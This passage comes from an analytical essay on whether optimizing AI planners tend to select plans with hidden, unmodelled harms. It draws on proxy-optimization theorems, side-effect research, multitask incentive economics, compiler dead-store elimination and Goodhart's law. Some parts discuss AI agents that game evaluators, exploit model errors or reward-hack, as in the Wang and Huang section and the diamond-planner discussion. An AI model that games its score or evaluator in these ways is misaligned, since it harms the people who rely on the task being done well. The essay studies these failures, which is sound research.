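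Greenblatt answered that the few variables in the specification may depend on everything else. Suppose a planner reroutes freight and the specification requires only that no hospital run out of insulin. Whether a hospital runs out could depend on the weather, a strike, a warehouse manager's holiday, and how other firms respond to the new routes. Greenblatt compared the task to building a system that predicts the next word, but only in scientific papers written in lower case. That restriction removes almost none of the difficulty. He accepted that conventional tools can prove useful things about code and bridges, but he couldn't imagine a world model that greatly extends what people can check without itself being smart.

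Skalse's best counterexample is a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. It would need deep knowledge of one subject but little else that a drug-designing AI system knows. Ammann gives a similar case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. You could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any protein it can make could let it in through any protein on the surface of human cells, without predicting how often a patient will cough. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot trained entirely in simulation. Its designers used three extra springs to represent the contact between ball and soft rubber, the hardest part to model. The robot beat most humans, though nobody had a certified bound on the error.

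Ammann limits the claim to subjects that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks it fits badly where individual people's choices matter, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots. One of the sharpest critics, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates have well-understood closed domains in mind when they discuss feasibility and AI in general when they discuss importance. I find it hard to see—

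given the limits that Ammann sets—how proofs of this kind could cover an AI system that works mainly by talking to people.

Skalse's argument covers only the harms that somebody thought to specify. A proof that a bridge won't collapse, for example, doesn't rule out the bridge silting up a harbour downstream.

It also leaves open where the model's remaining errors will turn up. Skalse imagines a developer who wants to be sure that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. The developer trains a second network to predict what the rules allow, estimates how often it is wrong, and proves the result relative to that network. This is much better than asking people to look for wins against the program, since the rules of chess are far easier to learn than good play. Skalse grants that the program might target the network's errors, but a single error can raise the risk in some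 positions and lower it in others. Suppose the network wrongly rules out en passant captures, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares past it. The program will overrate moves that expose its pawns to such a capture and play them too often. It will also miss its own chances to capture that way, so it will reach those positions too rarely.

### Side effects as gaps in the model

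Research on side effects treats unmodelled damage mainly as an oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every fragile object the robot might encounter.

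The natural remedy is a general penalty for changing things. Penalizing every difference from the starting state is too crude, because the robot would resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues prefer to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive, although stopping suddenly is not passive for a robot that is carrying something heavy. Another option is to learn the penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. If the robot gains little or nothing from causing damage, even a small penalty will prevent it.

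A penalty that the planner calculates inside its world model cannot register a change that the model doesn't represent. It can reduce hidden harm only if plans that disturb less of what the model represents also tend to disturb less of what it leaves out. That's plausible for a robot that keeps its distance from shelves, but less so for a plan whose only unusual feature is that it pours a chemical down the drain.

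Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, emphasize missing knowledge even more. They argue that side effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. The developers later added this knowledge.

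Their examples differ in whether the damage improves the score. The seagulls delayed the cars. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that smeared animal faeces around a house did not get the floor any cleaner by doing so, and another in South Korea gained nothing when it caught the hair of a sleeping woman. But a car that drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians arrives sooner. In the toy model, $\Delta$ is positive for the puddles and zero or negative for the others. A few anecdotes can't support an estimate of how often each happens, but they show that "the model was incomplete" is compatible with either side's view of what the search does.

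Harms that survive testing are also likely to hurt an agent's score less than the average harm does. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects that prevent an agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while those that don't affect the task are hard to spot during design. Developers will therefore tend to remove damage that lowers the score and miss damage that leaves it unchanged or raises it.

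Saisubramanian and colleagues' remedy can be used to measure $\Delta$. The agent learns from feedback which of its actions people dislike, then avoids them as far as it can without lowering its main score by more than a set amount, called the slack. If a car can avoid every puddle by taking thirty seconds longer, splashing people saved it at most thirty seconds. They don't recommend the method for safety-critical harms, because it puts the task first.

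Amodei and colleagues only partly support the incidental view. They write that an agent may cause major disruption "if doing so provides even a tiny advantage", which is the selection argument. They also expect side effects to be negative on average, because the world already partly reflects what people prefer, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. In experiments on side effects, researchers can decide whether causing damage benefits the agent, so the results should be interpreted with that choice in mind.

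### Planners that avoid fooling themselves

Another part of the case concerns how planners work and starts from the two children. Only the child who wants a good rating from his mother has a reason to fool her.

An AI system might care about diamonds themselves, rather than about how an evaluator rates its plans. Suppose it starts from the plan of doing nothing, considers five changes at a time, and adopts the first one that increases the number of diamonds it expects. It can also predict where its thinking is likely to lead. If exploring some scheme would probably leave it with a false belief about diamonds, it has a reason to stop, because false beliefs about diamonds lead to fewer diamonds. Plans that would fool it are therefore mistakes by its own standards, though they would be successes for a system that wanted only a high mark from an evaluator.

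People who favour this design add that the system's values don't have to be perfect. People who love pink diamonds and people who love white ones would both produce diamonds if they became vastly more capable. Someone who likes sweets would still like them after losing one of the many small habits that make up that liking, such as salivating at the word. On this view, values guide the search for plans, so they don't have to withstand a search for their weak points.

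The main reply is that the system itself decides what counts as being fooled. If its idea of a diamond differs slightly from its designers' idea, it may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while the designers see a loophole in the concept they tried to teach it. The conflict between the designers and the system remains, but the description leaves the designers out. Another reply is that the contrast with evaluators is too sharp, because an evaluator can learn, and can mark a plan down for looking suspicious. Defenders of the design accept that using an evaluator is harmless in itself, since someone can pick the most enjoyable-sounding of five plans for the afternoon without aiming for high marks. The trouble starts when a high mark is the planner's main goal.

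For hidden harm, the reply seems right to me—

a system that guards against false beliefs about diamonds has no reason of its own to care about the aquifer under its factory. If pumping more water yields more diamonds, it will adopt one small change after another that pumps more water, without ever being fooled about anything it values. Considering five changes at a time makes this slower but doesn't alter its direction.

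The design does remove one way that damage and score can go together, which is through plans whose high score is false. It also limits the search to 5,000 plans, from a thousand rounds of five changes, so the system will almost certainly not find a siren world that makes up one in $10^{120}$ of the possibilities unless something leads it there. And if the system cared about people and knew that its model was incomplete, it would have a reason to find out what lies under the factory before pumping. Its relative risk could then fall below 1, but only because its designers had managed to make it care about more than diamonds.

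### Uncorrelated and rare

Hidden harms are both incidental and unimportant only if they are uncorrelated with the score and rare among ordinary plans. Uncorrelated harm can still be common, as with the builders and the buried cables. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot that dirties a rug whenever it pushes a box across one. Moving the robot from a bare office to a carpeted one raises the base rate of harm, even if the planner and its objective stay the same and the dirt never affects the score.

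A low base rate gives no protection against selection either. Since the frequency of harm among chosen plans cannot exceed 1,

$$\text{relative risk}\;\le\;\frac{1}{b}.$$

The rarer hidden harms are among ordinary plans, the more selection could increase their frequency. If three in ten ordinary plans carry a hidden harm, selection can make such plans at most about three times as common, whereas if only one in a million does, it could in principle make them a million times as common. Rarity doesn't make such an increase any more likely, though.

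The incidental view can be right in practice even if the correlation isn't exactly zero. In the toy model, with a base rate of one in a thousand, the relative risk stays below 2 as long as $\beta\Delta$ is less than about 0.7. So the view can still hold when damage helps the score a little, provided the search is weak or noisy.

The points about undirected errors and planners that avoid fooling themselves concern the correlation, and they don't apply to cases where damage actually saves time or brings in water. Skalse's examples of bridges and protocols concern the base rate, but only for properties that somebody specified. In another discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender gave the example of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a fixed script. Serious hidden harm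 may well be rare for a task like that. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this extends to ambitious tasks, because most ways of avoiding what the specification counts as a catastrophe might still be highly undesirable.

The base rate also depends on what counts as harm. Amodei and colleagues may be right that side effects are bad on average, even if most are as minor as scuffed walls. Counting every scuff will give a high base rate and perhaps no correlation between harm and score, but the correlation may be strong, and the base rate very low, if only deaths count. Rarer harms also make the correlation harder to detect. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 5,000 ordinary plans contains about five harmful ones, too few to show whether harmful plans tend to score higher than the rest.

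## Whether limited resources tie gains to hidden damage

When a harm is too rare for a sample of plans to show whether it correlates with gains, it helps to know what could cause such a correlation. The simplest possible cause is a limited resource that both depend on. If a factory's output and the maintenance of its machines draw on the same working hours, plans with more output will tend to leave less time for maintenance. This can happen without a hostile planner or a strange loophole.

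### A fixed supply and an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They describe a state $s$ of the world by $L$ numbers, called attributes. Human utility, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. A state is physically possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a limited supply. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

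The designer cannot write down everything people care about, so gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of them. The system then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system works.

Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Since well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is already at the limit, and raises revenue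 and engagement quality equally.

| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Sum of the measured two | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because raising a low attribute takes few resources. At the start, a small gain in revenue lowers well-being by about a seventh as much, but by (7, 7, 1, 1) the same gain lowers it by seven times as much. Diversity and well-being fall throughout, including while utility climbs from 16 to 20. In this example, then, raising the score comes with unmeasured damage from the first step, though for a while the measured gains outweigh it.

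Theorem 1 generalises the last row. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, describes the mechanism as taking resources from the forgotten attribute and applying them elsewhere.

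Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this isn't surprising and that the final state may not be bad. If the site had started at (1, 1, 2, 2), with most of the supply unused, utility would have started at 6 and still ended at 14.1.

### When a loss is certain

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must end badly. For every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

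has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, a low enough floor under even one omitted attribute guarantees that full optimization brings utility down to $u$ or lower. The theorem also runs the other way. If the set is not compact for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the system can push as high as possible while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

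The condition can fail, as it does for money held in two accounts. If utility is $s_1+s_2$ and the constraint is $s_1+s_2\le 10$, then (1000, −990) is as good as (5, 5), and a system that keeps moving money into the first account never does any harm. The condition therefore excludes things that people would always exchange at a constant rate.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

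$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of the supply spent on it. The set is compact if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount. Most of this is ordinary economics.

The low floor is a stronger assumption. On the website the floor is zero, so utility cannot drop below 14.1 once the system has used the whole supply on the proxy. Outcomes can be "arbitrarily bad" only if something can get worse almost without limit, but a feed's diversity reaches its minimum when it repeats a single video.

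Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for solutions. If the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in utility. This works for an attribute the planner can observe but not for a sub-state, and a penalty for side effects has the same limitation.

The other solution is for people to replace the proxy as the world changes. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and then the only safe move is to switch it off at once. Theorem 3 therefore assumes an *efficient* robot, one that disturbs attributes no more than its gain in the proxy requires. It shows that such a robot raises true utility near the starting state if the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities there and gives them the same values people do.

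On the website, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers chose the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the proxy no longer helps.

Frequent updates can extend the improvement, provided the system moves slowly enough between them. But the designers must know the sensitivity of the attributes they leave out in order to choose the right ones to include. The method suits attributes that people can see but can't practically include in an objective. It does little to prevent damage that nobody has noticed, and the omitted attributes still decline while the method is working.

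### Which things compete

Theorem 1 depends on the assumption that $C$ rises with *every* attribute, so that lowering anything people care about gives the planner something it can use. Many attributes don't satisfy this assumption. The colour of the smiley faces, for example, used no material, so making it uglier would not have freed material for more faces. If an omitted attribute uses nothing the planner needs, the exchange in the proof frees nothing, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that attribute to decline.

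Other things help each other. Let $m$ be a factory's output and $h$ the condition of its machines, with the constraint

$$m^2+h^2-mh\le 75.$$

The last term means that output takes fewer resources to produce when the machines are in better condition. The highest possible output is now 10, and reaching it requires $h=5$. A planner that places no value on $h$ would therefore still keep the machines in fair condition. But it would not do the further maintenance that people want for its own sake. Output and $h$ sum to 15 under its plan, while the highest possible sum is about 17.3, with both at about 8.7.

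Economists have a name for each case. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure only part of an employee's work. In their leading example, critics of bonuses for test scores fear that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Write $t_1$ for the effort a teacher puts into the tested skills, $t_2$ for the effort put into the untested ones, and $C(t_1,t_2)$ for what the effort costs the teacher. (This $C$ is a personal cost, not the constraint above.) Since nobody pays for $t_2$, the teacher raises it until a little more would cost more than it is worth to them, where $\partial C/\partial t_2=0$. Differentiating that condition shows how untested work responds when a bonus raises tested work:

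$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Because $C_{22}$ is positive, the effect of rewarding tested skills on untested teaching depends on the sign of $C_{12}$, which measures how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and rewarding one reduces effort on the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and rewarding tested skills also improves untested teaching.

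When tasks are substitutes, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus for measured work shrinks as the unmeasured work gets more valuable, and can fall to zero. For example, a builder may divide a fixed amount of attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care over details, which the customer cannot. If the job is worthless without care, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality, because the bonus would lead the builder to focus only on finishing on time. The employer can also separate the tasks, for example by having different teachers cover basic skills and higher-order thinking. A planner's designers could similarly set aside hours or money that the planner cannot reassign.

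*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this theory to AI agents. Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an agent with a finite budget of effort puts less than the ideal amount into any aspect of quality that nobody evaluates. They call this result inevitable, but they assume that each aspect needs its own effort, so effort spent on one is unavailable for the others. They concede that the effect is weaker when an unevaluated aspect can "free-ride" on a related one that is evaluated, as when reasoning that improves accuracy also improves coherence.

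Their shortfall is also measured against an ideal, not against an earlier level of quality. Their agent gives some weight to every aspect of quality, whether or not it is evaluated. In their model, if the budget grows and everything else stays the same, the agent puts more effort into each aspect, including the unevaluated ones. Unmeasured quality therefore improves in absolute terms as the agent gets more capable, whereas in the website example it goes to zero. The website's optimizer gives no weight to what its objective omits, so the comparison suggests that even a little such weight matters a good deal.

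Wang and Huang expect more tools to make matters worse. Each pair of tools can interact, so with ten tools an agent may have 55 aspects of quality to get right, and with a hundred tools 5,050. Evaluation budgets are unlikely to grow that fast. This is a good reason to expect more hidden variables when agents have many tools, but the count doesn't show how many of those variables compete with the score.

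### Evidence from factories and schools

Experiments on people have found both positive and negative values of $C_{12}$. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered bonuses for output to workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices in five Chinese firms. Managers couldn't tell which worker had made a faulty item, but the researchers secretly hired inspectors who could. Output rose by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. Among workers who normally earned a flat wage, output rose by 29 per cent and defects by 97 per cent.

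Workers who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. This isn't strong evidence that quality was unaffected, because a rise in defects would have been hard to detect. Across the whole experiment, 1 per cent more output came with about 1.9 per cent more defects, so a 3.7 per cent gain would imply only about 7 per cent more defects. Their everyday piece rates may also have lowered quality before the experiment.

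Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because workers in those studies knew their employer could see the unrewarded part of the work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories offered output bonuses on tasks where managers did observe quality, and it found no loss of quality. If that explanation is right, visible side effects don't reliably predict hidden ones, at least for people, who worry about their reputation.

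By contrast, a trial in 300 Indian primary schools found no tradeoff between rewarded and unrewarded subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report that teacher bonuses for mathematics and language scores raised those scores by 0.27 and 0.17 standard deviations after two years. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. They suggest two reasons. Indian teachers had much unused capacity, since a quarter were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. And in a system built around exams, preparing pupils for a test may differ little from teaching them well.

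Unused capacity changes the correlation in a way that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose each plan has a total effort $E$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and puts a share $a$ of it into measured work and the rest into hidden work. Let $a$ have mean $p$ and variance $v$ and be independent of $E$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{measured},\text{hidden})=p(1-p)\,\sigma^2-v\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2).$$

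With $\mu=10$, $p=0.5$ and shares that vary by a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance is about +1.2 if total effort has a standard deviation of 3, and about −0.8 if it has a standard deviation of 1. Plans that do better in one place tend to do better in others if the plans differ mainly in total effort, but worse if they differ mainly in how they divide a similar total.

If total effort is limited, the plans with the best measured results use all the available effort and put all of it into measured work. In a weak search, high scores may therefore go with good hidden work, while in a strong search over the same plans, they may go with poor hidden work.

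### Protection that costs time

The website optimizer's world model may include well-being even though its score ignores it. If the world model also omits an attribute, the planner can take a resource away from that attribute only if the model records the resource as free. Suppose someone cleans a machine's filter during its quiet hours each night, but the factory's scheduler lists those hours as idle. A planner scored on output will fill them with production, leaving no time for cleaning. If the scheduler had marked the hours as unavailable, even without giving a reason, the cleaning could continue.

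Compiler optimization is a well-documented case of this in software. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and most compilers also try to make the result faster. One standard method, dead store elimination, deletes any step that stores a value nothing will read. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015) describe a function that reads a password, computes a scrambled version of it, overwrites the original with zeros and returns the scrambled version. Since nothing reads the zeros, the compiler may delete the step that writes them. The program then gives the same answers slightly faster, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the program may be able to read it.

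Dead store elimination is not a compiler bug. Researchers have formally proved it correct, and the widely used compiler GCC applies it by default whenever optimization is on. The proofs use a model of the computer that includes the program's variables but treats a function's local values as lost once the function returns. In a real machine, those values stay in memory until something overwrites them. Memory that holds zeros and memory that holds a password are therefore different states of the real machine but the same state in the model, which makes the difference between them a sub-state in the strict sense.

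D'Silva and colleagues also show that the same method of proof can expose the leak if the observer is allowed to see more. They treat a proof as a game in which an analyst picks a run of the optimized program and the compiler's writer has to find a run of the original that looks the same to the observer. The writer always wins if the observer sees only the values that go into and out of functions, but the analyst wins if the observer can also see leftover memory.

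This harm is selected only as a side effect of saving time. If hardware wiped memory whenever a function returned, without taking any extra time, the compiler would still delete the programmer's wiping step and save the same amount of time, but no password would survive. The surviving password therefore contributes nothing to the speed. Deleting the step causes both the saving and the exposure, so a rule that favours the saving also produces the exposure. In the toy model, $\Delta$ is the time saved, which may be only a few instructions' worth. Even a tiny $\Delta$ is enough, because the rule takes every such saving it finds.

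As with the factory's leaking machine, the compiler's model includes the resources a protection uses but not its benefit. The same is probably true of many protections outside computing, because time and money are easier to model than a theft that doesn't happen. Other optimizations cause similar damage. Cryptographers sometimes make two branches of a program do equal amounts of arithmetic, so that nobody can infer a secret from the running time. A compiler treats the extra arithmetic in one branch as redundant and simplifies that branch, which brings back the difference in timing.

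Checking for such losses afterwards can be much harder than checking that the program still works. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) prove that a computer can verify the correctness of a dead store removal in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal opened a new leak. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that the work can grow exponentially. Deng and Namjoshi avoid this problem by using a cautious version of the optimization that keeps some steps it could safely have removed. They also show that correctness does guarantee security for several other compiler transformations.

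Once people know about a particular harm, they can often protect against it without giving up much. Security-minded programmers have long known that compilers can remove the erasing step, and *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveys the techniques they use to prevent it. Microsoft supplies a special function for the purpose. Turning off optimization altogether would also work, but D'Silva and colleagues estimate that it makes programs about five times slower. The remedies that avoid this slowdown need a programmer who knows which step matters. D'Silva and colleagues add that programmers often misuse one of the standard remedies, a keyword that tells the compiler to leave a variable alone, and that compilers sometimes handle it wrongly.

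The pressure to save time can also remove harm. If a careless programmer copies the password into a second variable that nothing reads, dead store elimination can delete the copy, making the program safer. Limited resources favour plans that skip demanding steps, whether those steps protect people or endanger them. They make neglected maintenance and missing safeguards more likely, because neglect takes few resources. Falsifying the display on someone's computer takes extra work, so a planner scored on speed has a reason to leave it out unless the false display brings some gain.

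## Whether choosing the top-scoring plan also chooses hidden errors

Gains and hidden damage can occur together even when no resource links them. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, as when a predictor mistakes glass for diamonds. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely an overrated plan is to outrank the accurately scored ones.

### The optimizer's curse

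Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which studies analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so an analyst who takes it at face value will on average be disappointed by that amount. With a thousand such options the highest estimate averages about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9.

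The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) At a separation of one, the analyst also picks the best of the three options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a blind choice. So the curse affects the forecast, but the chosen option may still be the best one available. If all three options are worth zero, for example, choosing the most overrated one is no worse than choosing either of the others.

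Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the best guess at an option's value is half its estimate. If the errors are twice as large, the best guess is a fifth of the estimate. A familiar plan with the smaller errors that scores 3 is adjusted to 1.5, and an unfamiliar plan with the larger errors that scores 5 is adjusted to 1, so their order reverses. If all the errors were equally large, the adjustment would shrink every score in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

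The adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are for each kind of plan, and a model's general accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from randomised trials, and the analyst evaluates the choice on separate data. The model still predicts a result comparable to the best one possible when the real result is zero, because the optimizer picks a treatment from a region with little data, where a mistake barely affects average accuracy. The case is stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression behaves similarly when there are many variables.

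### One harmful plan in a hundred

Whether the curse leads to hidden damage depends on the scores that harmful plans receive. Suppose one in 100 available plans carries a hidden harm, and the safe plans' scores follow a standard normal distribution. The planner picks at random from some top-scoring fraction of all plans. This table gives the share of its choices that carry the harm.

| Scores of the harmful plans | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
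|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the safe plans | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | 7.5% | 32% | 73% |
| Two standard deviations lower on average | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 550,000 |
| Same average, twice the spread | 2.6% | 12% | 50% |

In the first row, the planner's scores can be as wrong as you like without affecting the harm, provided that they are equally wrong for harmful and safe plans. In the second row the relative risk is 32 for the top 1 per cent and 73 for the top 0.1 per cent. For a plan with score $s$, the odds of harm are

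$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{2s-2},$$

which pass even at a score of about 3.3. A planner that only ever sees plans scoring around 1 would meet the harm about once in a hundred choices, and tests on such plans would not suggest that it becomes the usual case higher up. In the third row, selection works as a safety measure that nobody designed.

The last row bears most directly on the optimizer's curse. Harmful plans there have more scattered scores than other plans, so a search for the top score picks out those that scattered upwards. The harm would look incidental at first, because harm and score are uncorrelated across all plans. This pattern could arise if plans that are unfamiliar to the model are both harder to score and more likely to damage something. A factory schedule that runs a press faster than anyone has run it before may be an example, since the model's forecast of output could be far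 off in either direction and the press may also shake the building's foundations. Scoring errors and damage plausibly often go together, but the curse itself only concerns the scatter in scores.

A Bayesian adjustment would help in the last row because it would mark down the widely scattered plans. It wouldn't help much in the second row if the harmful plans score higher because they really are faster or cheaper, since their scores would then be right about everything they measure.

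### When large errors are common

The shape of the errors matters as well as their average size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with the equation

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal (what people actually want from a plan), $M$ is the measure by which the planner ranks it, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. To test it, El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the plans with the highest $M$ and calculate how well $M$ still correlates with $G$ among them. In most of the paper they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

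If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top plans fades to zero extremely slowly. With an overall correlation of 0.99, it stays strong until the planner is choosing from roughly the top one in 50 billion plans. Beyond that, the score gradually becomes useless for telling the remaining plans apart, although stricter selection still raises the expected value of the goal. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point, beyond which stricter selection neither improves nor harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the loss of a useful correlation the weak form of Goodhart's law.

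In the strong form, the correlation turns negative. This can happen when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose its probability density falls off as a power of its size, $x^{-\beta}$, and that the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1. A plan with goal value $g$ needs an error of at least $m-g$ to reach a high bar $m$. Under a power law, an error that exceeds some level exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. The average measure among the plans that clear the bar is therefore

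$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta=4$ and a bar of 10, plans that clear the bar have an average score of 15 if their goal value is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1. The worse plans need bigger errors to clear the bar, and they overshoot it by more on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this for how selective a planner can safely be. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. They calculate that a planner should be no more selective than the top 49 per cent when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Choosing safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

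These alarming thresholds depend on the errors being heavy-tailed, the goal having an upper limit, and the two being independent. If the goal is heavy-tailed too, the trouble can start much later. In one of the paper's examples, the rule predicts that it starts at about the top 1 in 256, but it actually starts at about the top 1 in 4 million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the errors', the measure becomes a better guide as the planner selects harder, because extremely good results are then more common than extremely large errors.

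When errors are independent of goal value, plans that score at least $m$ are also no worse, on average, than a random draw. A plan with goal value $g$ reaches that score with probability $P(\xi\ge m-g)$, which never falls as $g$ rises, so better plans are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. In the power-law case, the expected goal value rises as $m$ increases, then falls sharply back to what it would be with no selection, which is worse than stopping earlier. But a harm that consists only in a low value of $G$ has a relative risk of at most 1, so the 2024 theorems about independent errors do not support the view that search makes hidden harm more common than its base rate.

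### Errors that depend on the goal

With hidden harm, the measure's error is almost by definition not independent of the goal. If a plan does damage worth $L$ that the measure leaves out, its true value is $L$ lower and the measure is too high by $L$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that the goal and the error are probably not independent in practice, and they prove a worst case for dependent errors. Even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens when the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst plans, which is a more extreme version of a similar case in the last row of the table.

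El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how quickly users become hooked on what it shows them. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the designers' measure and users' real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, delivered a satisfaction of only 986, while the best version would have delivered 56,539. They don't treat this as compelling evidence about practice, since they chose the model and the designers' mistake themselves. But it does show that the top-scoring version can satisfy users poorly even when the measure and satisfaction are strongly correlated overall.

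*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection gets ever stricter.

| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
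| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

(Their "strong" is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, which requires only a negative correlation among the top plans.)

When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign outcome whether or not the two are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. If the goal has variance $a$, the discrepancy has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected goal among plans above a high bar $m$ is approximately

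$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between goal and measure across all plans. If the two are jointly normal, a measure that is positively correlated with the goal among ordinary plans is also positively correlated with it among the top-scoring plans, so the designers can learn the sign of the effect from an ordinary sample.

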